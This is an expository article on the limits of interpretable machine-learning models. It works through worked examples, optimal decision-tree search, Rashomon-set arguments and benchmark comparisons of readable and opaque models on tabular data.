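# The limits of interpretable machine-learning models: restricted forms, changing contexts and the lack of a framework for interpretation

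## What an interpretable model is

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past cases, that turns measurements of a new case (its features) into a prediction. Interpretable machine learning builds these functions in forms a person can read, such as a decision tree with a few branches, a card of points to add up, or a set of curves, one per feature. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such models, partly because a doctor or a judge can check the calculation by hand. By contrast, people cannot directly follow the computation of an opaque model, often called a black box. Large neural networks are opaque, and so are ensembles that combine the predictions of hundreds of trees.

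Critics make three criticisms of interpretable models, and evidence can bear on each. The first is that the readable form restricts what a model can represent, so the best interpretable model makes more errors than the best opaque one on the same data. The second is that an interpretation of such a model holds only for the task and data behind it. If so, the interpretation should change when the model is refitted on other patients or with other features, and the fitted model should make more errors when it is used elsewhere. The third is that there is no agreed framework for judging an interpretation. This would be false if two analysts who drew different conclusions from two models of the same data had a common procedure for deciding who is right.

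Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), who build interpretable models, concede in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that the traditional kinds typically lose some accuracy on problems that are highly nonlinear or have many features. They also concede that the importance such a model gives to a feature can be unstable when features are correlated.

### A constraint on form

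*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a widely used definition. An interpretable model is one whose form is limited so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain, such as a physical law or the rule that predicted risk must not fall as a risk factor rises. Rudin wants such models to replace opaque ones in high-stakes decisions and argues that they need not be less accurate.

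Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the definition into an optimisation problem. The analyst picks a model form, meaning the set of functions that the fitting method may choose from, and looks for the member *f* of that set that makes

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f)

as small as possible, where z₁ to zₙ are the training cases. For a tree, the penalty may be the number of leaves, the end points that carry the predictions. If the loss counts wrong classifications and C is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than one training case in a hundred. Hard constraints can come on top, for example a ceiling of ten leaves.

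The choice of penalty depends on the domain, and Rudin accepts that no all-purpose definition is possible. Using few features helps with a table of patient records, but it would not make an image classifier interpretable if the model looked at only five pixels. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) likewise treats linearity and sparsity as properties that a designer chooses to match a given user. Rudin's definition is also broad enough to include a lightly constrained neural network whose output must rise with one particular feature, even if nobody can make sense of the rest of the network. The three charges concern a stricter sense of interpretability, in which people can read how the model computes its predictions.

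A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, leaves the model opaque and uses a separate method to explain its predictions after training. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, even if the model's predictions are wrong. For instance, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. An approximation can then reproduce the scores using a feature that the original model never uses. Outsiders cannot determine whether this happened with COMPAS because its formula is secret.

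Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. This holds for explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but not for partial statements, such as that a network ignores a person's postcode, which can be exactly true.

### Three notions of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people can mean when they call a model transparent.

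A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from its inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. A screening score for sleep apnoea that Rudin and colleagues reproduce easily meets this definition. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are referred for testing. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and is referred, but without hypertension she would score −2 and would not be.

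A model's size matters more to its interpretability than its type does. A decision tree 20 levels deep needs at most 20 yes-or-no tests per prediction, so each prediction is quick to work through, but the tree can have over a million leaves, too many for anyone to survey. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are inherently interpretable. A large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

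A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree may represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features are not decomposable, even if their arithmetic is simple. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model may look meaningful but can change with the choice of other features. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Without those features, vaccination is presumably in part a proxy for frailty.

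Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution. The methods that train deep networks have no comparable guarantee, and neither do those that train some readable models. The usual algorithms for growing decision trees, such as CART (1984), choose one split at a time from the top and never revise a bad one. On a small benchmark called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf CART tree that has 69.4% test accuracy with a 9-leaf tree that reaches 73.2%. The smaller tree comes from GOSDT, a newer method that optimises accuracy and size together. Someone who had compared only the CART tree with a neural network would have blamed the tree form for errors caused by a poor search.

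### The main families

Sparse linear models multiply a few features by weights and add the results. Points scores are sparse linear models with small whole-number weights. One example is the apnoea card, which a doctor can memorise.

A decision tree puts each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. A rule list is a one-sided tree, written as a chain of if-then-else statements. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, else if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, else if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

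A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve: g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve over one feature, and g is a fixed rescaling (for probabilities, usually the log-odds). The GA2M adds terms for pairs of features, which an analyst can draw as heat maps. However, 20 features allow 190 pairs, and a readable model can keep only a few.

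Symbolic regression searches mathematical expressions for a short formula that fits the data. The result can look like a law of physics, but the search takes a lot of computation, and quite different formulas may fit about equally well.

Nearest-neighbour models keep the training cases and predict from those most similar to the new case. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, four of the five patients most similar to a new patient did not have Covid, so the model predicts that the new patient does not have it either. Prototype models instead compare the new case with a smaller set of typical examples, or typical parts of images.

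A concept bottleneck is a neural network that first predicts concepts people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. If the second step is simple, people can read it, but the part that detects the concepts stays opaque.

### Two readings of an interpretation

An interpretation is a statement that somebody reads off a model, and it can be about the model or about the world. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two activities model audit and scientific inference, and complain that researchers often run them together. Their running example has a researcher called Laura, who uses records from schools in Portugal to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. Both grades run from 0 to 20. Her fitted line is

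predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

where 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese. As a statement about the model, the 0.77 means that one more point in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77 points. This is true by arithmetic, and would be true if someone had invented the data.

As a statement about the world, it means that pupils who score a point higher in Portuguese score on average about 0.77 points higher in mathematics, and that claim needs evidence. Laura's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91, but the interval depends on her modelling assumptions, including that the relation is a straight line. The claim that better teaching of Portuguese would raise mathematics grades needs further assumptions, because the data show only that the two grades are correlated.

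How much trust a statement about the world deserves depends partly on how well the model behind it predicts. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for, which equals one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the mean. On new data, R² can be negative. Laura's line has a mean squared error of 16.0 on test data, and a neural network that she fits afterwards has 8.9. If the grades had a variance of 25, those errors would correspond to an R² of 0.36 and 0.64. The network had all the available features and the line had only one, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable form.

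Good prediction does not guarantee that a model's weights show which features are associated with the outcome either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which criticises post-hoc explanation, describes a loan model that uses age although age has no association with default. The same thing can happen with plain linear weights. Suppose that default depends only on a person's financial strain, *s*. The lender records a distorted measure of strain, *s* + *a*, and also records *a* separately, where *a* is an effect of age unrelated to strain. The best linear model gives recorded strain a weight of 1 and the age effect a weight of −1, which recovers *s* and so predicts default perfectly. An auditor would be right to report that the model uses age, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude from its weights that older people default less.

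A model's readability is not evidence that it is true. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable with the measured gravitational constant or with a constant of 1, because interpretability depends mainly on an equation's form. They reserve "explainability" for the link between a model and domain knowledge. Other researchers use it for post-hoc accounts of opaque models, so the term has no settled meaning.

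### When the data change

Analysts usually test a model on cases drawn at random from the same collection as the training cases. The data may differ when the model is in use, which is called distribution shift. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift, according to what changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Applying Laura's line to a school where many pupils score below 8 in Portuguese would be an example, because the line is based on very few such pupils.

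In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 20% of a clinic's patients have flu, two in three patients with a fever have it. If only 2% have flu, about one in seven patients with a fever do.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without becoming any more able to repay. A given ratio may then indicate a higher risk of default than it did in the training data.

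Distribution shift does not change what a fitted model computes, so a correct statement about the model stays correct in a new hospital or a new year. The criticism that interpretations depend on their context must therefore apply to statements about the world, or to refitted models.

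## What restricted model forms cannot express

Even if an analyst had unlimited data and could find the best model of a chosen form, such as the best tree with ten leaves, that model might still make more error than noise in the outcome makes unavoidable. This excess is the form's approximation error. In practice, the analyst has a limited sample and usually ends up with a worse model of the same form. The additional error is the estimation error.

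A tighter constraint leaves fewer models to choose from. The best of them cannot be better than the best of the larger set, so approximation error rises or stays the same. But with fewer candidates, a bad one is less likely to fit the sample by luck, so estimation error tends to fall.

For example, let a feature *x* take values evenly between 0 and 1, and let the outcome be *x* plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A tree with *m* leaves of equal width predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. Because *x* varies within a leaf, the tree has an approximation error (in mean squared error) of 1/(12m²). Each average uses about *n/m* of the *n* training cases, which adds an estimation error of about 0.25m/n. With 100 cases, the total error is 0.026 for 2 leaves, 0.015 for 4 leaves and 0.026 for 10 leaves. With 10,000 cases, the best number of leaves is 19, so a limit of 4 leaves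 that helps with 100 cases would hurt with 10,000.

The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of a tree. With 20 yes-or-no features, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, count 8,000 different trees with at most two tests in a row, and 941 million with at most three. According to a standard result called the Occam's razor bound, there is a 95% probability that none of *M* models has a true error more than

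√((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)

above its training error. If every way of labelling the leaves counts as a separate model, then with 1,000 training cases this margin is 9 percentage points for the smaller set of trees and 12 for the larger one. The bound is pessimistic because it has to cover the unluckiest tree in the set. It also does not guarantee that any tree in the set has a low training error, which depends on whether the form suits the task.

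### Four worked examples

**A product of two features.** Two independent features each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. A drug would behave like this if it helped patients with one variant of a gene and harmed patients with the other by the same amount. Whichever value the first feature takes, the outcome is +1 as often as −1, and the same is true of the second feature. In an additive model, any curve that isn't flat therefore adds error, so the best one predicts 0 for every case and has an R² of 0. A GA2M can fit the outcome exactly because it can include a term for the pair.

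An additive model does somewhat better if it only has to predict the sign. The rule "predict +1 only if both features are +1" is right for three of the four combinations. No additive rule gets all four right, because the scores for the two combinations with equal signs always add up to the same total as the scores for the other two.

The result also depends on the population. If each feature is independently +1 in 90% of cases, the best additive model has an R² of 0.78, even though the outcome is still the product of the two. This is because only 1% of cases have −1 on both features, and the model can fit the other three combinations closely.

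The GA2M also fails if the outcome is the product of three such features. For any values of two features, the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on the third, so every heat map is flat and R² is 0. A tree with 8 leaves that tests all three features fits the outcome exactly. An analyst could add terms for triples to the GA2M, but 20 features have 1,140 triples. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, add that such terms are hard to interpret because no picture of three features is comparable to a heat map of two.

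Suppose households fall into arrears exactly when their expenses exceed their income, and the two amounts are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The boundary between the two groups is then the diagonal of a unit square. A linear rule that checks whether expenses minus income is positive classifies every household correctly, but an ordinary decision tree can only split the square parallel to its sides, so it can only approximate the diagonal with steps.

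A decision tree can approximate a diagonal class boundary across a unit square by dividing the square into *m* vertical strips and cutting each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each strip then has two leaves and two misclassified triangles of area 1/(8m²). The tree therefore has 2m leaves and misclassifies 2m × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m) of the square. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves.

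With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the 50-leaf tree has a penalized error of 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51, the same as a single leaf that is wrong half of the time. Of these trees, the one with the lowest penalized error has 8 leaves and misclassifies 6.25% of the square.

Some methods allow slanted cuts, which would solve this task with one test. Hu and colleagues leave out slanted cuts because these can make a tree less interpretable. Slanted cuts also enlarge the search. With 1,000 cases and two features, there are at most 1,998 different cuts parallel to an axis, but about 500,000 at any angle.

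**A sum of many features.** If the outcome is the sum of 20 independent features with equal variance and equal weight, a linear model limited to five of them explains a quarter of the variance (R² = 0.25), and it needs 18 to reach an R² of 0.9. A decision tree grows much faster than the linear model. If the features are +1 or −1, each test determines the value of one feature, so a tree that makes five tests on every path has 32 leaves and an R² of only 0.25. An exact tree would need 2²⁰ leaves, which is over a million.

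Sparse models do much better when features are correlated. If every pair of the 20 features had a correlation of 0.5, a model using five of them would reach an R² of 0.875, because those five would carry much of the information in the other fifteen.

| Task | Additive model | GA2M | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | R² 0 | exact | exact with 4 leaves |
| Product of three features | R² 0 | R² 0 | exact with 8 leaves |
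| Diagonal boundary | exact | exact | 1% error with 50 leaves |
| Sum of 20 independent features | exact with 20 curves, R² 0.25 with 5 | exact with 20 curves, R² 0.25 with 5 | R² 0.25 with 32 leaves |

Each readable form suits some tasks and fails on others, so choosing one means making an assumption about the task. An analyst who picks an additive model assumes that the effects of the features mostly add up, while one who picks a small tree assumes that a few thresholds separate the cases. Rudin and colleagues, who defend interpretable models, also match the form to the data, recommending trees for categorical data with complicated interactions and additive models for continuous data with interactions between two features at most. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods, likewise builds on the premise that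 no single algorithm is best for every dataset.

Analysts often do not know in advance which interactions their data contain. One remedy is to fit an opaque model as well. Large ensembles of trees make weaker assumptions than readable models, and with enough data they can come close to the right answer on all four tasks. If the ensemble predicts much better than the readable model, the readable form may be unable to express some pattern in the data. Rudin and colleagues describe a physician whose points score for seizures uses only one feature and isn't very accurate. Software then shows that an ensemble does much better, but also that other points scores come close to the ensemble, so the form was adequate and the search had missed better scores.

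The four tasks are extreme cases. They have no noise, and in the two products the effects of single features cancel exactly. Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model very sparse almost always reduces its accuracy, but deny there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Only measurements on real data can show how often the restrictions matter.

### Searching for the best sparse tree

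Even when a good small tree exists, an analyst may not find it. A four-leaf tree can represent the product of two features exactly, but neither feature improves the predictions by itself. CART chooses one split at a time, so it does not favor either feature for the first split. If the data also contain irrelevant features, CART may start with one of those because of a chance pattern in the sample.

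There are too many possible trees to try them all. With 20 features, there are 941 million trees with up to three tests in a row and more than 10¹⁸ with up to four, because each larger tree consists of a first test and two of the smaller trees. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a tree of a given size can represent a dataset, so no known method is guaranteed to finish in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Improving an existing tree can be just as hard. In *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025) allowed only a fixed number of changes of one kind, such as moving a threshold, and found that minimising the errors is still NP-complete in general. The problem becomes manageable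 if the data have both few features and few distinct values per feature.

These are worst cases, and clever methods can often avoid most of the search. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty *C* per leaf. For each set of training cases that can reach a node, GOSDT treats finding the subtree that adds least to this total as a separate problem. The answer doesn't depend on which tests led to the set, so GOSDT solves each problem only once, even if many different paths lead to it.

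For every problem, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the lowest total penalty. The upper bound starts at the total penalty of a single leaf that predicts the more common outcome. The lower bound starts at the penalty for one leaf plus the errors that no tree can avoid, which occur when cases have identical features but different outcomes. GOSDT then tries each feature as the next test and adds up the bounds of the two resulting groups.

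Take 100 patients with different features, 40 of whom are ill, and let *C* be 0.01. A single leaf that predicts "healthy" has an objective value of 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. Testing for fever produces two groups of 50, one with 35 ill patients and one with 5. With one leaf for each group, the tree misclassifies 15 + 5 patients and has an objective value of 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, which becomes the new upper bound. If the search has established that the two groups produced by testing for cough contribute at least 0.12 and 0.11, every tree that starts with cough has an objective value of at least 0.23. GOSDT can then discard all of these trees without finding the best tree for either group.

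The penalty rules out additional trees. Each extra leaf adds a penalty of *C*, and splitting a node can correct at most half of the cases in it. Hu and colleagues proved that the best tree therefore never splits a node that holds less than 2*C* of the data. When *C* is 0.01, that is 2% of the cases.

Whenever a bound improves, GOSDT updates the problems that depend on it. Once the two bounds for the whole dataset meet, no tree has a lower objective value on the training data. If the analyst stops earlier, the remaining gap is the most by which any other tree could improve on the best one found. A proof of optimality, which CART does not provide, helps assess the charge that readable forms are too restrictive. If an optimal tree still makes many training errors, the analyst knows that a better search would not help at the chosen penalty on tree size.

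Numerical features make the search much larger. GOSDT turns them into yes-or-no features, one for every midpoint between neighbouring values, so a column with 60 different ages becomes 59 features. An older shortcut ignores any cut between neighbouring cases that have the same outcome. But Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

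Researchers have therefore looked for ways to speed up the search by giving up part of the guarantee. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) take the candidate cuts from an opaque ensemble fitted to the same data and use the ensemble's errors to guess the lower bounds. This makes the search orders of magnitude faster. The resulting tree has a guarantee relative to the ensemble, but it is not proven to be optimal.

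In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) optimise only the first few levels of a tree and initially fill in the rest greedily, one split at a time, because bad splits do more damage near the top. They report that exact methods can handle shallow trees and tens of features but struggle with hundreds. They also cite studies in which the gap between greedy and optimal trees averages one or two percentage points but reaches ten on some datasets.

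*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) derives its bounds for deep trees from the fact that adding one training case to a dataset raises the lowest achievable number of errors by at most one. Moving a cut past a few cases can therefore change the result only a little, so each cut the method has evaluated limits how good nearby cuts can be.

Points scores are also hard to optimise. With 20 features and whole-number weights from −10 to 10, there are about 10²⁶ possible scores. Rudin and colleagues show how fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them can go wrong. The weights 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on become 5, 6, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which removes every feature except the first two from the score. As in the sum of 20 features, the removed features may matter a good deal together.

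### When a readable form stops being readable

Adding leaves, curves or pairs can reduce approximation error but makes the model harder to read. On the diagonal boundary, a tree with an error of 0.1% has 500 leaves. McTavish and colleagues calculated how deep a single tree must be to be as flexible as an ensemble, measuring flexibility by the largest number of cases that a form can label in every possible way. For an ensemble of 100 trees, each three tests deep, a single tree 15 tests deep is enough. A full tree of that depth has 32,768 leaves. The calculation is conservative, and they note that a much smaller tree may reproduce a large ensemble's predictions on a particular dataset, because the predictions are only yes or no and tend to change in few places.

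There is no agreed size at which a model stops being readable. Rudin and colleagues cite a 1956 psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. By that standard, even the 9-leaf tree for Monk 2 is at the limit for a reader who must keep all of it in mind. Sudjianto and Zhang give decision trees four stars out of four for explaining single predictions but only two and a half for explaining the model as a whole, and they give additive models three and a half for both. These ratings are their own judgement, not results from tests with readers.

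Babbar and colleagues cite two user studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of the studies also found that deep trees were easier to understand than shallow trees with the same number of leaves. Limiting depth is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the number of leaves, although it often makes the search faster. McTavish and colleagues note that methods which limit only depth can produce needlessly complicated trees because they do not penalize extra branches.

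Some of a decision tree's leaves may exist only to fit a few unusual cases. According to *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers*, ignoring a small number of cases can shrink the optimal tree substantially. But the smallest model isn't always the clearest. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender may prefer several small models, such as one for length of credit history and one for past defaults, with a larger model combining their results. A model's size also depends on how its rule is written. A tree needs 1,024 leaves to represent the product of ten features, which a formula can express in one line.

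The pairs in a GA2M also make its curves ambiguous, because the same predictions can be divided between curves and heat maps in different ways. Suppose the model's prediction is x₁ + x₁x₂. The fitting method can put x₁ into the curve for the first feature and x₁x₂ into the heat map, or it can leave the curve flat and put everything into the heat map. In the second case, someone who looks only at the curve would conclude that the first feature has no effect of its own. To prevent this, Sudjianto and Zhang describe GAMI-Net, a model fitted with a constraint that keeps the effects of single features separate from those of pairs. Without such a constraint, a reader has to look at a feature's curve and all of its heat maps together.

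Finally, even a short model is not decomposable, in Lipton's sense, if its features mean nothing to the reader. Guidotti and colleagues require every feature to stand for something clear to the user without further explanation. Pixels and fragments of words rarely meet this requirement, but some constructed features do. In the arrears example, an analyst could add the difference between expenses and income as a feature, and a tree with two leaves would then be exact and easy to understand. A weighted sum of 19 loan characteristics might shorten a tree just as much, but a loan officer would learn little from a test of whether that sum exceeds 0.7. Whether a feature is clear also depends on the reader. The diffusion capacity of the lungs, a feature in Guidotti and colleagues' Covid-19 example, is familiar to a lung specialist, but most patients would need an explanation before they could follow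 a tree that uses it.

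## How much accuracy the restrictions cost on tabular data

Tabular data have one row per case and one column per feature, like a hospital's patient records. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how much accuracy a readable model loses on such data. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. Rudin calls it a myth that they must. She argues that when the features are meaningful, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as neural networks and boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists.

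Breiman's "generally" and Rudin's "often" allow both to be partly right, so what matters is how often the restrictions reduce accuracy and by how much. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of datasets. The remaining 10% can still matter. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in errors compared with always predicting the most common outcome. If that guess is wrong in 40% of cases and a complex model is wrong in 10%, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's power is wrong in 13%, which is 30% more errors than the complex model makes.

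Rudin also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset, because analysts can improve the data once they understand what a model has learned from it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significantly larger gains, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse. However, the final model doesn't have to be readable, because an analyst can use a readable model to find mistakes in the data and then fit an opaque model to the corrected version.

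### The CORELS rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's main example from criminal justice is the three-rule list for predicting arrest within two years, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. The CORELS algorithm derived it using data from Broward County, Florida, and proved in less than a minute that no other rule list had a lower sum of errors and penalty for length. COMPAS, the proprietary score, uses more than 130 factors but had similar rates of true and false positives on the same data.

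The long questionnaire may also make COMPAS less accurate in practice than in tests. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

But matching COMPAS doesn't show that a rule list can match the best opaque model that machine learning could produce from the same data. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. The studies that Rudin cites alongside this comparison are more relevant. They found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

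In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones on FICO's data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin explains such results with an argument about the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given form whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If the best model misclassifies 30% of the training cases and the margin is one percentage point, every model of that form that misclassifies at most 31% belongs to the set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman used the name for datasets that many different models describe about equally well.

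*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) formalizes the argument. Many datasets have a large number of near-best models, and a set that large probably includes a simple one. An accurate simple model therefore probably exists for these datasets, even if nobody has found it yet.

**Noisy data admit many near-best models.** In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in medicine and criminal justice, where chance strongly influences outcomes. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of cases and another 14%. If recording errors reverse a random 20% of the outcomes, the measured error rates become 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so if near-best means within 3 points of the best model, the worse model now qualifies.

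Noise also makes it harder to tell from a sample which model is better. In the same example, the variance of the first model's error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Complex models then tend to do much worse on new cases than on the training cases, and an analyst who checks for this will choose a simpler form. When Semenova, Chen and colleagues increased the noise in four real datasets, such checks favoured shallower CART trees. They also found on 19 datasets that near-best models make up a larger share of all the models of a simple form than of a complex one.

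This supports small trees over large ones, but an analyst can also average many trees, which makes predictions on noisy data more stable without making the model readable. Even when a shallow tree beats a deep one on such data, an ensemble may beat both. The advantage of simple forms also shrinks as the sample grows.

**A large set of near-best models probably contains a simple one.** In their 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues first calculate what would happen if the simple models were a random sample of the complex ones. If there are 8,000 simple models and one in 10,000 of the complex models is near-best, the chance that the simple ones include at least one of these is

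1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

If only one in a million models is near-best, the chance is below 1%. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

The argument can also be made without the random sample, by assuming that every complex model has a simple counterpart with nearly the same predictions and that a small change in predictions changes the error only slightly. If both assumptions hold, the simple counterpart of the best complex model is nearly as accurate. Whether such counterparts exist depends on the readable form. For example, no additive model closely matches the predictions of a tree that computes the product of two features.

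Even if the argument is sound, an analyst can't confirm in advance that it applies, because it depends on an assumption about true errors, which nobody can observe. Suppose some simple model's true error is within one percentage point of the best complex model's. Then, with 1,000 training cases, there is a 95% probability that the best simple model's training error is at most 4.9 points above the complex model's true error.

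Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest checking indirectly, by running several standard methods and seeing whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large and the search for a simple model worthwhile. But this check can mislead. With enough data, a random forest and a neural network could both learn the product of three features almost perfectly, and their similar performance would not show whether a GA2M could learn it.

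They also found that as a form became more complex, the lowest training error first fell and then stayed roughly constant, while the share of near-best models declined. This happened on all 52 datasets they took from a public repository. They propose choosing the complexity at which the error stops falling. This method can show that a larger tree would help little, but it can't rule out that a different kind of model would do better.

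**Finding the simple model is a separate problem.** Semenova and colleagues accept that the search can be NP-hard, as it is for small trees, and that for some model forms no fast method is guaranteed to come close to the best model. A large Rashomon set makes the search more promising, although the models in it may depend on different features.

### Benchmarks of interpretable models

The existence argument does not establish how often readable models match opaque ones, so researchers have fitted both to the same data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. Ten of the tasks were regression (predicting a number) and ten were two-class classification, according to Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026),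 in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Two of the common methods, linear or logistic regression and decision trees, were readable. The five opaque ones were random forests, two programs for boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost), a standard neural network and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables.

Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This claim is modest because a few datasets on which an additive model matches the best opaque one are enough to refute a strict trade-off. Additive models could still be much less accurate on other datasets, and the study's twenty are too few to rule that out. If one task in ten had strong interactions that additive models cannot express, a random sample of twenty tasks would have a 12% chance of including none.

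*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly states that additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the datasets are small. CoGA2M, an additive model by Dimitriadis and colleagues, ranks in the top third of about thirty methods on a benchmark of 300 datasets. They report that it performed worse without terms for pairs of features, but that adding terms for triples brought no significant improvement in initial experiments. Tasks like predicting the product of three features may therefore be uncommon in practice. But CoGA2M computes terms for every pair of features, so its rank does not show that a GA2M with few enough pairs for a person to read would perform as well.

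Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, restricted to readable models. They used 137 regression datasets and 79 binary classification datasets, all from real applications. They tested nine methods on regression and seven on classification, with four used for both, making twelve different methods in total. The settings kept the models fairly small. For example, ordinary decision trees could have at most six tests in a row.

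In regression, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) had the best average rank. An EBM is an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, each correcting some of the remaining error, and it can also include interactions between some pairs of features. Symbolic regression came next, together with polynomial regression and IGANN, an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks. Decision trees, nearest neighbours and linear models ranked lowest. The difference in R² between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant.

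In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, did poorly. The results of the other five methods overlapped too much to rank them clearly. Billa and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model detects. A score based on predicted probabilities gave no clearer ranking.

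The characteristics of a regression dataset helped predict which method would do well. Linear models performed poorly on nonlinear data, while all methods performed similarly when one feature was highly correlated with the outcome. Billa and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict the methods' average performance on a dataset from properties such as its size and how well a linear model fits it. These predictions had an R² of 0.64 for regression but only 0.28 for classification, where the forest could rarely predict which of two classifiers would do better. Billa and colleagues therefore advise analysts to try several readable methods on a classification task.

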